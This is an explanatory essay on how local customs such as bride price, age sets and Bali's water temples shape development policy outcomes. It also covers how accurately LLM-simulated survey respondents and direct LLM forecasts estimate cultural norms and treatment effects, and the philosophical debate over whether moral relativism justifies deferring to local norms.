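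None of this makes the custom just. Under the model, it pays parents for something that belongs to the marriage their daughter is entering. Critics add that a wife may feel unable to leave a bad marriage if her parents would have to return the money. Ashraf and colleagues call the net effect on women's welfare unclear, and someone who objects to anyone paying for a bride could accept all the study's results without changing their mind.

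A ministry deciding where to build schools can use bride price to predict where they will increase girls' schooling, even if some unmeasured trait is the actual cause. A ministry considering a ban on the custom needs to know whether the payment itself motivates parents to educate their daughters. If it does, a ban could reduce girls' schooling, but if bride price is only a marker, a ban would leave their schooling unchanged.

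### Free schooling in the same country

Indonesia also abolished primary school fees in 1977 and 1978. Children born from January 1966 onwards were young enough to get at least one free year, while slightly older children had paid throughout. Fujisaki compares the two and finds that free schooling raised girls' primary completion by 4.1 to 4.6 percentage points and boys' by about 3. The benefit to girls did not detectably differ between groups with and without bride price.

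Fujisaki suggests that when a fee cut saves a family money now, the family has less need of a future bride price to make schooling worthwhile, whereas a nearer school mainly saves travel time. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the marriage-market model above, where *k* covers every kind of cost, so a fee cut should also have helped bride-price groups more. The model may be too simple, and the fee study may have missed a modest difference. The study also partly measures who stayed in school rather than who started, because the first children to benefit were already enrolled.

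Despite this uncertainty, "bride price predicts girls' schooling" is too general a claim for a ministry to use in a forecast, because the custom mattered for one policy and apparently not for another in the same country and decade. The two policies also reinforced each other, since removing fees generally did more for primary completion in districts that had received more schools.

### Age groups, colonial medicine and water temples

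*Culture, Policy, and Economic Development* (Bau, Lowes and Montero, 2025) reviews many more cases. One of the clearest comes from a study by Moscona and Seck of who shares money with whom. In some East African ethnic groups, young men of similar age go through initiation together and form an age set, whose members owe one another support for life. In other groups, a person's main obligations are to the extended family.

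In a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya, households in age-set societies that received nothing still spent more when a larger share of people their own age received transfers. Transfers to older or younger cohorts had no such effect, and neither pattern appeared in family-based societies. In Uganda, the government expected a pension for people over 65 to help their grandchildren as well. *Searching for Fish in Trees (緣木求魚)?* (Moscona, Nunn and Robinson, 2026) reports that the pension improved children's health where family ties dominate but had no effect on it where age sets do. The pension helped the elderly in both places, but an official who wanted to help children would need a different programme in the age-set districts.

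Memories of how earlier officials behaved can change a policy's effect. Between 1921 and 1956, the French army ran campaigns against sleeping sickness in what are now Cameroon, Gabon, Chad, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic, forcing people to take drugs with harmful and occasionally fatal side effects. Lowes and Montero used archives to map the campaigns and found that places with more exposure now have lower child vaccination rates. People there are also more likely to refuse a blood test, and World Bank health projects are less successful. A briefing that attributed these refusals to "traditional beliefs" would miss much of the cause and probably recommend the wrong remedy. People whose families suffered under one medical campaign have a reason to be wary of the next, and changing who speaks to them about vaccines may help more than giving them more information. In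 an American experiment with about 1,300 Black men, those who saw a Black doctor were significantly more likely to agree to preventive care than those who saw a doctor of another race.

In Bali, priests at water temples used a ritual calendar to decide when farmers across a whole watershed would plant and irrigate. Planting in step kept pests under control. Officials regarded the temples' role as superstition, and in the 1970s the government, with World Bank guidance, pressed farmers to drop the calendar and plant new rice varieties more often. When farmers stopped planting in step, pests destroyed crops. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing worked out the temples' role in controlling pests. His account has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect as the school studies do, but it shows that a custom can have a practical function that officials and attitude surveys would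 miss.

### Does a local manager help?

If local knowledge matters this much, projects should do better under people who have it. Bau and colleagues tested this with 2,902 World Bank projects, which the Bank's own evaluators had rated from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). Projects with a manager from the country concerned scored 0.12 points higher, against an average of 4.09, after the researchers adjusted for region, sector and starting year. That difference is equivalent to raising about one project in eight by one grade.

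This is a correlation, and Bau and colleagues present it as one. The Bank used to discourage staff from running projects in their home countries, so the managers who ran such projects anyway may have been unusually able or experienced. Controlling for years at the Bank made no difference to the result, but years are a crude measure of ability.

The researchers also had no record of where managers came from, so they asked an LLM, GPT-4o, to guess from their names. For 444 managers, they could compare the guess with the country of the person's first degree on LinkedIn, and the two matched 61% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be random, since a Spanish or English surname fits many countries, so we can't assume they would tend to hide a real association, as random errors would. Even when the guess is right, the manager may not understand local norms. Someone from the capital may know the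 ministries well but understand no better than a foreigner why farmers in a distant province consult a temple. The finding is a reason to run a proper test, but it is too weak to justify a hiring rule.

### Taking traits as given

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished trait-taking projects, which accept a society's existing characteristics and work within them, from trait-making projects, which succeed only if they change at least one of those characteristics. Moscona and colleagues have now revived this distinction.

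Hirschman's example was transport in Nigeria, where he saw tension between ethnic groups, widespread corruption and foreign staff being rapidly replaced by Nigerians. A national railway needs a single workforce. Ethnic quotas would make that workforce hard to coordinate, but hiring without them could let one group take over the railway, and customers elsewhere would stay away. Lorries avoided the problem because many small firms, owned locally in every region, could share the same roads. The railway might have been cheaper in theory, but it depended on cooperation between ethnic groups in a way that lorries did not.

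Moscona and colleagues classify traits in two further ways. A trait is "manipulable" if policy can change it directly. It is "vertical" if people can reasonably rank its forms from worse to better for welfare, as with access to health care, and "horizontal" if they cannot, as with national heroes. They call a trait "reverse vertical" when the form that outsiders assume is worse is actually better, at least in that place, as with Bali's temple calendar. They argue that economists assume too readily that traits can be ranked and changed. Using an LLM to classify registered trials, they found that 81% of those about norms, beliefs and similar traits made both assumptions.

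Two experiments suggest that fitting a programme to its setting can help. In rural Niger, researchers added one of two courses for women to a package of cash and training. One course taught individual goal-setting, while the other taught women to plan and negotiate with their households and neighbours, which is how they normally make decisions. Both raised confidence, but only the second produced statistically significant gains in household consumption and women's businesses a year later. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, committees of young men supervised a village health grant better than mixed committees did, but only in villages with age sets. Even there, neither health nor the amount of missing money changed significantly.

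### Policies that changed norms, and policies that backfired

Policies can change local norms, which weakens the case for taking cultural traits as given. When Indonesia and Ghana introduced pensions, fewer adult children followed the custom of living with their parents after marriage, presumably because parents no longer needed their support. Parents also spent less on educating the children who would have supported them. India reserved the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. In villages where this happened twice, parents and teenagers came to have more similar hopes for girls and boys, and the gap in schooling between girls and boys narrowed. Another Indian programme held classroom discussions about gender equality for more than two years, and pupils still reported more equal attitudes and behaviour two years after it ended.

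Direct attempts to change norms can also do serious harm. In Rwanda, a government programme put couples through 22 weeks of group discussions meant to promote equality and prevent violence at home. A study of 2,042 couples found that violence by partners rose by 5 to 10 percentage points among participants, depending on the type, and by 7 to 17 points among couples in the same villages who did not take part. Interviews suggested that women had come to expect more equal treatment while their husbands had changed much less. In the United States, state equal rights amendments in the 1970s made women more likely to believe in equality between the sexes and men much less likely to do so.

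There is some evidence that governments can change people's circumstances and let attitudes follow, but this approach can also backfire. One study found less domestic violence in Rwanda as coffee mills expanded and gave women more work. But after Indian reforms gave daughters a right to inherit, families whose first child was a girl were 4 percentage points less likely to have a second girl, apparently because parents now saw daughters as more costly.

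Bau and colleagues offer two reasons why simply banning a custom so often fails. A person who abandons it alone may face serious social penalties, and the custom may meet a need that the ban ignores. To anticipate these problems, an office planning to change a norm can ask whether enough people will change together, whether husbands and wives will change at the same pace, and what the custom does for those who follow it. The office should also measure harm directly, because a survey of attitudes would have made the Rwandan programme look better than it was.

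Working with a norm is not always acceptable, because sometimes the norm itself is harmful. Female genital cutting is the hardest case. Moscona and colleagues report that some bans coincided with earlier marriage and higher maternal mortality, and that a woman who refuses alone may face ostracism. They describe a more promising programme that kept much of the coming-of-age ritual but removed the cutting, which led to large and lasting reductions in cutting. A milder form of cutting is a riskier compromise. Researchers in Somalia found that families who adopt it may stay with it instead of giving up the practice.

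### Ranking traits requires a choice of outcomes

Whether a trait is vertical is partly a technical question. Close family ties may hold back growth in one country and support it in another, as Moscona and colleagues argue they did in South Korea's family-owned firms. Evidence can in principle settle which effect they have in a given country. But to rank traits "for welfare", someone must also decide which outcomes count, which is a value judgment rather than an empirical question.

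In the studies that Moscona and colleagues cite, private land ownership led farmers to grow more crops for sale, while collective ownership reduced inequality. Among the Mapuche of Chile, individual titles were associated with more paid work and more education, but also with the loss of Mapuche land to large estates. People can agree on all these effects and still disagree about which system is better. Word choice can hide such value judgments. Economists often call money given to relatives a "kin tax", while psychologists call it "prosocial spending", and using either term in an AI-drafted briefing implies a judgment about the custom.

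Moscona and colleagues suggest giving weight to the outcomes that a society itself cares about. They cite the idea, common in much of Africa, that wealth consists of people more than possessions. A programme to reduce births may therefore make families poorer by their own standard. This usefully corrects outsiders' assumptions, but it leaves open whose standard within the family it is. The account they quote from northern Nigeria describes accumulating "wives and children, clients and trading friends", which is a husband's view of wealth. His wives may see the burden of another pregnancy differently.

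Calling a policy trait-taking does not settle such questions either. In a camp for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, an experiment offered paid work to either husbands or wives. Work for the husband improved both spouses' wellbeing, while work for the wife improved only hers. Moscona and colleagues count this in favour of accepting the patriarchal household as it is, at least in the short run. An official who values women having their own income could see the same results and still choose to offer the work to wives. The women's clinic raises the same problem, because home visits and the consent rule would both count as trait-taking.

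## Using AI to estimate norms and forecast effects

A health office choosing between the three clinic designs needs two kinds of numbers for its own district. The first kind describes people as they are now, such as the share of husbands who would object to home visits. The second kind measures treatment effects, which are the changes a policy causes compared with what would have happened without it, such as how many more women get care under Y than under the ordinary clinic. An AI tool can describe people well and still predict treatment effects badly, so the office has to check each ability separately.

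### Four ways to get a number

The office can survey real people. A random sample of 400 women can estimate a share near 50% to within about 5 percentage points, and respondents can raise objections that nobody in the office thought of. But surveys are slow, and some women will not tell a stranger the truth about their husbands. A survey of current norms also doesn't measure a policy's effect. To measure that, the office needs a trial or a comparison between places with and without the policy, like the Indonesian school study.

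Synthetic respondents are LLMs prompted to answer a survey as a person of a given description would. They are much quicker to survey than real people. An official could have answers from 3,000 simulated married women the same day, and could test twenty wordings of a question before using one in a real survey.

An older alternative is a statistical model, such as a regression that predicts people's answers from their age, education and home district. It needs real data, and it can't forecast the effect of a policy unlike any in those data. But it is inexpensive to run, and anyone can see what went into it.

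The office can also describe the policy and the district to an LLM and ask it to estimate the treatment effect without simulating anyone. The model can draw on whatever its training text contained about similar programmes, and it can give a range as well as a best guess. The official can see little of how the model reached its estimate, so trust in the estimate has to be based on the model's record on other forecasts.

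### How well models know local norms

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four leading models against a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents had rated how appropriate it is to flirt, talk, read a newspaper or do 12 other everyday things in ten situations. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in each society.

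The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation across societies between estimated and real ratings averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour than about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

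Asking the models in the local language helped a little, but none of the four recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia when prompted in English or in Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A health office usually needs finer distinctions, between districts or between ethnic groups within one district.

The human ratings came from samples that were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and telling one of the models to estimate students' ratings barely improved its accuracy.

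When the prompt named no society, the answers leaned towards the West. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The answers were not especially close to what Americans had actually said, so the models were defaulting to their own estimate of American views. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar skew with questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs. When a model answered as a "typical human", its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries on a standard map of cultural values. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's position.

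### Flattening and caricature

A simulated population can go wrong by making groups too alike, which researchers call flattening, or too different, which they call caricature. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure that detects both. For each question, it takes the spread of answers in every country and averages these into one cross-country distribution. It then measures how far each country lies from that average:

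CD = (1 / *NK*) × Σ D(*p*(*c*, *q*), *m*(*q*))

CDP = 100% × CD(simulated) / CD(human)

Here *p*(*c*, *q*) is the distribution of answers to question *q* in country *c*, *m*(*q*) is the cross-country average for that question, and Σ sums over all *N* countries and *K* questions. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is 100% when the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones, lower when the simulation flattens their differences, and higher when it exaggerates them.

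Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another answer yes to a question, so the average is 50% and each country's divergence from it is 0.073. If a simulation gives 60% and 40% instead, the divergence falls to 0.0073 and CDP is 10%, even though the simulated gap between the countries is still a third of the real one. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so readers can easily mistake a CDP figure for the share of the gap that the simulation preserves.

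Chae and colleagues compared three ways of prompting on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and on a personality test in three. Detailed personas, which listed traits such as a person's job, religion, values and hobbies, gave a CDP of 14–59%. If the shrinkage was even, the gaps between countries were about 37–77% of their real size. Naming only the country gave 184–501%, which on a similar assumption means gaps about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size. Shorter personas that the model expanded into a character gave 44–99%.

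The detailed personas flattened differences between countries partly because the researchers drew attributes for simulated Kenyans and Germans from the same fixed list. Abels and colleagues found that answers to prompts naming a country cluster far more tightly than real people's do, which may explain the caricature. If 60% of one country and 40% of another would say yes, but the model's answers are nearly always yes for the first and no for the second, the simulated difference is much too large. Eriksson and colleagues also gave models little more than a society's name, but asked for an average rating instead of a role-played answer, and found flattening.

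Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed these errors. In six of the eight combinations of model and survey, the detailed personas came closest to each country's real answers on the same divergence measure, but they also flattened the differences between countries the most. This is possible because the models' errors within each country were so large. Removing every difference between countries from the real values data would introduce an error only about 9% as large as the typical model's.

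The percentages may not hold for other models. Chae and colleagues used four fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and prompted them only in English. CDP also doesn't measure direction. A simulation that swapped Kenya's and Germany's answers would score 100%, so an office that uses the measure should also check that the groups are in the right order.

Large models also caricature people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but as much as 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. When the researchers used the simulations to pick which group to target, the simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the models picked the wrong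 group in 50–72% of cases, with larger models doing no better than smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple statistical method, a lookup table that returns the most common real answer among people of the same age group, sex, education, country and type of settlement. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports a similar comparison using 37 models and a Lithuanian workplace survey. On its overall measure of resemblance to real data, the best LLM scored 0.81, and a statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82. The LLMs tended to get the direction of relationships right, but they also produced significant indirect effects, in which one attitude works through another, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

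Adding more personal detail to the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to eight facts about each of many real Americans, such as income, religion and ethnicity. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, and the extra errors fell disproportionately on under-represented groups, which are often the groups whose customs an office knows least about.

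### Personas built from real answers

Abels and colleagues had more success using individual respondents' answers to the survey questions behind the cultural map. They turned each answer into a short description, for instance of how the person regards religion or authority. They then asked a model to answer other questions as that person, and averaged the results over many such people to get a prediction for the country. Across ten countries and a dozen models, these value personas usually predicted national averages better than a country name or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that are scarce in training data, such as Ghana.

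The simulated answers were still too uniform. A common fix is to raise the model's "temperature", which spreads probability over more of the possible answers, but on a rating scale this also drags the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

*q*(*k*) ∝ *p*(*k*)^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*(*k*))

Here *p*(*k*) is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *r*(*k*) is that answer's position on the scale, and *q*(*k*) is the adjusted probability. A temperature *T* above 1 widens the spread, and the researchers choose *β* to keep the average unchanged. They set *T* using all the other questions, then applied it to the one they were testing. The simulated spread came much closer to the human one.

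This calibration is designed to leave the average unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong one. The method also needs real answers from individuals in the population concerned, so it can extend a survey but not replace one. For the clinic, the office might ask 200 local women about authority, religion and family, and use their profiles to predict answers to questions it had no time to ask. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so the sample doesn't need to be huge. But Abels and colleagues tested only questions from one well-known survey, and did not test whether value personas predict how people respond to a policy.

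### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Suppose that 40% of women would attend the existing clinic and 43% would attend after a publicity campaign, so the campaign's true effect is 3 percentage points. One simulation estimates 50% and 53%, which are both 10 points too high but give the correct effect. Another estimates 38% and 46%, which are much closer to the true figures but overstate the effect at 8 points.

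*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this problem is common in practice. It uses a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Three LLMs predicted each participant's answers from their profile and the message, if they received one.

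On a 100-point scale, the LLMs' predictions of individuals' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two ordinary regression models. But the LLMs' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 or less for the regressions. The LLMs' effect estimates were not noticeably more accurate in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic (the correlation was 0.10).

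Choosing prompts for realism made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji first tested how well several prompts simulated people who had received no message, because an office planning a new policy has no treated people to test on. The most realistic prompt gave the model the real answers of six similar people. When they used it on the whole experiment, the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of tree planting, it rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which had the model consider a person's values and beliefs before answering, reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but choosing the most realistic prompt would not reliably have selected it.

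Li and Ji trace part of the problem to the models tying action too closely to attitude. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in the GPT model's simulated answers with the basic prompt. A health office could make the same mistake by asking simulated women whether they like home visits. Real women who like the idea may still not open the door, because a mother-in-law is at home or the nurse is a neighbour.

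But the tie between attitude and action can't be the whole explanation. The prompt that took the model through values and beliefs raised the correlation to 0.75 but gave the most accurate estimates of effects overall. Telling the model to treat attitudes and actions as separate made the action estimates worse for all three messages tested. The models also don't seem to represent how a particular message leads to action. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the estimated effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting showed no consistent pattern.

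The comparison with regression is somewhat unfair to the LLMs, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to data from real people who had received each message. No office has such data before it tries a policy. The observed effects are also noisy, since on average only about 80 people in each country received any one message. Still, the study shows that realistic answers are poor evidence of accurate effects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion on statistical grounds in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, arguing that resemblance to human data can never rule out systematic bias.

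*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of simulated experiments. Changing the policy in the prompt can also change what sort of person the model simulates. If the prompt mentions a clinic that requires a husband's consent, the model may answer as a more traditional woman than it would for the open clinic. The difference between the two sets of answers then reflects both the policy's effect and a difference between the simulated women. To check for this, Lin and colleagues suggest asking about something the policy cannot affect, such as the woman's age at marriage. If the answers differ between designs, the simulated women differ too. Lin and colleagues substantially reduced these differences by specifying the relevant traits in the prompt.

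Simulating people with a language model works better for ranking effects than for estimating their size. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The estimated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did, but were systematically too large. An office could reasonably use such a method to narrow ten leaflets to three before testing those three on people, at least in the United States.

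### Asking for the effect directly

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked LLMs to forecast study results directly, without simulating people. The models had no internet access and worked only from economists' public plans for the studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. To keep the models from remembering an answer, she used only results that came out after each model's training data ended.

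On 862 questions from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much an outcome varies between people). Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it in roughly 75–83% of cases, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The width of a range therefore gives an official some indication of how far off a forecast may be.

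Vivalt's findings are compatible with Li and Ji's because the two studies differed in several ways. Li and Ji used small, older models, while Vivalt used some of the strongest available. Vivalt's models forecast effects directly, whereas Li and Ji calculated them by subtracting one set of simulated answers from another. Li and Ji covered a single subject, and their largest errors were for an actual behaviour, while Vivalt's questions ranged from news reading to school mathematics. Vivalt's benchmark was also much easier to beat than Li and Ji's, which was a regression fitted to people who had already received the treatment. The strength of the models is probably not the main reason for the different results, since even GPT-5.1, the weakest model Vivalt tested, beat the benchmark.

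Vivalt's results give almost no evidence about accuracy across cultures. She does not break errors down by country or group, and 594 of the 862 questions come from two studies, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and the other on nursing home admissions. Only 15 questions come from Sierra Leone, six from Kenya, and one from a study of water use in India. The plans for the two largest studies also included pilot results, which could have helped the models, but the newest model still beat the benchmark comfortably when she excluded every paper whose plan included such results.

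For an outcome that half of people experience, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the typical error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 points. That is slightly more than the 2.5-point gain that new schools brought to girls in Indonesia's bride-price groups. A forecast could have a respectable error by Vivalt's standards and still miss the difference between those groups and others entirely. Since models understate how much everyday norms vary between societies, they may also understate how much a policy's effects vary, but none of these studies tests that. Asking a model about the Indonesian schools would not test it either, because the answer may have been in its training data.

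A direct forecast from a strong model is a good starting point for estimating the average effect of a familiar kind of policy, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that effect will hold in a group with unusual customs.

### Testing a forecast in the district

The office should write down its forecasts before it collects any data, with a range for each design and each group it cares about. It should give the model a full description of the policy and the district, because forecasts in Vivalt's sample tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans. The office should also record a simple forecast for comparison, such as average attendance at similar clinics elsewhere, because the model is useful only if its forecasts are more accurate than that.

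The local data should cover behaviour as well as opinion. Attendance records from existing clinics are the cheapest source. A short survey can then ask women which clinic they would use and what has stopped them before, and ask husbands and older relatives what they think and what they expect their neighbours to think. The last question helps show whether people enforce a norm or merely follow it. The best evidence for the treatment effect is a pilot in which the office randomly chooses which villages get Y first. With 400 women in each arm, the pilot could measure the difference in attendance to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap of 10 points, like the one between Y and Z, but not one of 3. The estimate would be less precise if women in the same village tend to act alike.

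LLMs can still help once there are real data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how to use a model's predictions within a trial to correct for chance differences between the groups, without biasing the result. The office can also compare simulated answers with real ones in a small sample and use the difference to adjust the remaining simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues warn that this calibration depends on conditions that researchers have to justify, and that the gain may be modest.

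An average can hide a failure in one group, so the office should choose in advance which groups to check. The obvious candidates are groups whose customs bear directly on the policy, such as women who need permission to travel, and groups that rarely appear in written sources, such as speakers of a minority language. A sample of about 100 women per group has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, so it will reveal only large errors. That is a reason to check four or five groups with larger samples rather than twenty with smaller ones. The office should compare the gaps between groups as well as the figure for each group, because flattening understates those gaps and caricature exaggerates them.

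Before the pilot starts, the office should agree on which results would count as failure. The clearest failure would be if the real figures reversed the choice between Y and Z. Another would be if the forecast had the wrong sign for one of the chosen groups, by more than the survey's margin of error. Forecast ranges can also fail by missing too often. If the office makes ten separate forecasts with 80% ranges, it should expect about two misses. Provided the outcomes don't all depend on the same event, four or more misses would happen by chance about one time in eight, but five or more only about one time in thirty.

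If the office has to decide before any pilot is possible, it can at least test the forecast. It can reverse the policy in the prompt and see whether the forecast changes direction. With synthetic respondents, it can also ask about something the policy could not affect and see whether the answers change anyway. A forecast that passes these tests may still be wrong, but failing either one is enough reason to stop using the model's figure for that outcome and rely on the local survey and attendance records until a pilot produces better data.

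## Deciding which norms may count as reasons

A tested forecast shows how a norm will affect each option, but not whether the norm is a reason to choose one. Suppose a ministry is writing the law on who inherits farmland when the owner dies without a will, and custom in one region gives a daughter half as much as a son. The custom's defenders say that a brother must house his sister if her husband dies or she never marries. The ministry can predict that some families will evade a law that requires equal shares, and it should plan for that. It also has to decide whether the region's belief that sons should get more is itself a reason for a law that gives them more.

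### Three claims called relativism

Someone who defends the custom by saying "it's their culture" may be making any of three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a group's standards, so "daughters should inherit equally" could be true for one society and false for another. Normative relativism is the claim that people should not interfere with practices based on a morality different from their own. A ministry that followed this rule would write the region's custom into law.

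Cultural relativism is a simple version of the metaethical claim, and people who hold it often assume that deference follows.

The descriptive claim is partly true but easy to overstate, because some disagreements that look moral are about facts or circumstances. If brothers house their widowed sisters, the custom's defenders and critics may both want to provide equally for every child and differ only about how. The ministry can check how many widows without a home of their own live with a brother. If few do, the custom doesn't provide equally for every child, even by its defenders' own standard.

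### Why deference does not follow

Suppose everyone accepts the facts, but people in the region still believe that sons should get more, and people in the capital still believe that all children should get the same. The ministry can't work out what to do from this difference alone. Societies also disagree about how to treat other people's moralities, so nobody can derive a neutral rule of mutual respect from the fact that moralities differ.

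That last point comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*, he attacks a popular argument for deference that he calls vulgar relativism. Its premise is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", understood in terms of what helps that society to function. Its conclusion is that people in one society are wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But "wrong" in the conclusion is supposed to hold for everybody, and the premise rules out that sense of the word. A consistent believer could say only that leaving others alone helps the believer's own society to function, which is a different and doubtful claim.

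Williams thought the argument's appeal came from a shift in wording. A person says that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti of West Africa, then that it was right among the Ashanti, and finally that sacrifice among the Ashanti was right. The same shift could occur within a single sentence of an AI-drafted briefing. "The half share is right for this region" might mean that people there accept the custom, that it holds their society together, or that it is just.

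Whether a society needs its values to survive depends on what "society" means. If the ministry defines the society by its values, it cannot survive without them by definition. If the ministry means the people and their descendants, the claim that they need those values to survive is usually false, and Williams remarked that forgetting Welsh does not kill anyone. Between these extremes there are real discoveries, such as that a custom supports much more of people's lives than outsiders had noticed, as with the water temples of Bali. Williams thought such findings extremely important, but said that they "cannot take over the work of deciding what to do".

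A more careful relativist can avoid the contradiction, but only by giving up the conclusion that everyone ought to be tolerant. If moral truth is relative, then "people ought to be tolerant" is also true only relative to some groups. A society whose standards require it to spread equality would be right, by those standards, to impose equal shares on the region. Some psychological studies find that relativists tend to be more tolerant than other people, but this finding about their attitudes doesn't show that relativism implies a duty of tolerance.

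Many officials also hesitate because outsiders have so often interfered ignorantly and brutally. Williams accepted that history but asked whether a burglar who finds the homeowner trying to murder somebody must stay out of it because he is trespassing. A bad record gives a ministry good reason to consult more and to doubt its own understanding, but it cannot show that every intervention is wrong.

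### What Harman and Wong defend

The best modern relativists don't rely on the vulgar argument. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, finds it implausible that something is wrong whenever a group thinks so, and points out that this looks like a universal moral principle anyway. His own argument assumes that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. It also assumes that people can accept different demands without any such failing. It follows that two people can be subject to different moral demands even though no deeper moral demand on both of them explains the difference. Harman's example is cruelty to animals. He thought most middle-class Americans were bound to avoid it, but that the Hopi, as an earlier philosopher had described them, were less strictly bound.

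This kind of relativism gives a group no authority over its own members. A daughter who understands the half-share custom, has thought it through and still rejects it is not bound by it, however many of her neighbours accept it. The official who drafts the law is also bound by the demands she herself accepts, which may include treating women and men equally.

Harman suspects that some professional criminals reject the demand not to kill without any mistake or mental defect, and he concludes that the demand doesn't apply to them. Many philosophers would sooner give up his first assumption than accept that conclusion. Harman also traces morality to implicit agreements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that a few powerful people may have dictated the terms. Where men own the land, a daughter may have gone along with the half share because she had nothing to bargain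 with.

David Wong's relativism has stricter limits. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong holds that morality exists to help people cooperate and to help individuals flourish, and that human nature restricts how it can do this. For example, because people are partly self-interested, any adequate morality needs a norm of reciprocity, under which people return good for good. Many moralities meet these conditions, including some that put family and community first and others that put individual rights first. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) calls the result a "bounded plurality".

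On this account, the half share might belong to a sound morality if brothers give their sisters real support in return. A custom under which daughters work on the farm but receive neither land nor support would fail the reciprocity test in any society.

Wong does argue from relativism to restraint. In earlier work he proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If some moralities differ fundamentally, fewer interventions will meet this test. But the principle protects the daughter too. A law that halves her share interferes with her, and lawmakers who can only appeal to custom have not justified it to someone who rejects the custom on reflection. Wong now argues that every adequate morality includes "accommodation", which means seeking peaceful coexistence, learning from opponents and compromising where possible.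 This is sensible advice for a ministry, but it rests on the universal part of his theory rather than on his relativism.

### Whose norm is it?

A relativist also has to explain why local custom binds anybody. The philosopher David Velleman, who defends relativism, concedes in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that local mores seem to lack normative force. The natural answer is that mores bind members because members accept them, but then the ministry has to find out which members accept them.

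Suppose 65% of adults in the region support the half share, but only 40% of women under thirty do. A briefing that reports "the community supports the custom" would accurately describe the majority's view but misrepresent most of the people who will soon bear the cost. If the ministry consults a council of elders, it may never learn of the difference, because the people who speak for a culture often have a stake in the answer. Amartya Sen made this point about governments that cited "Asian values" to justify authoritarian rule, though Asia also has long traditions of tolerance and dissent. Williams noted that vulgar relativism was once popular with liberal British administrators in West Africa, and that African nationalists might well deplore its tribalist and conservative implications.

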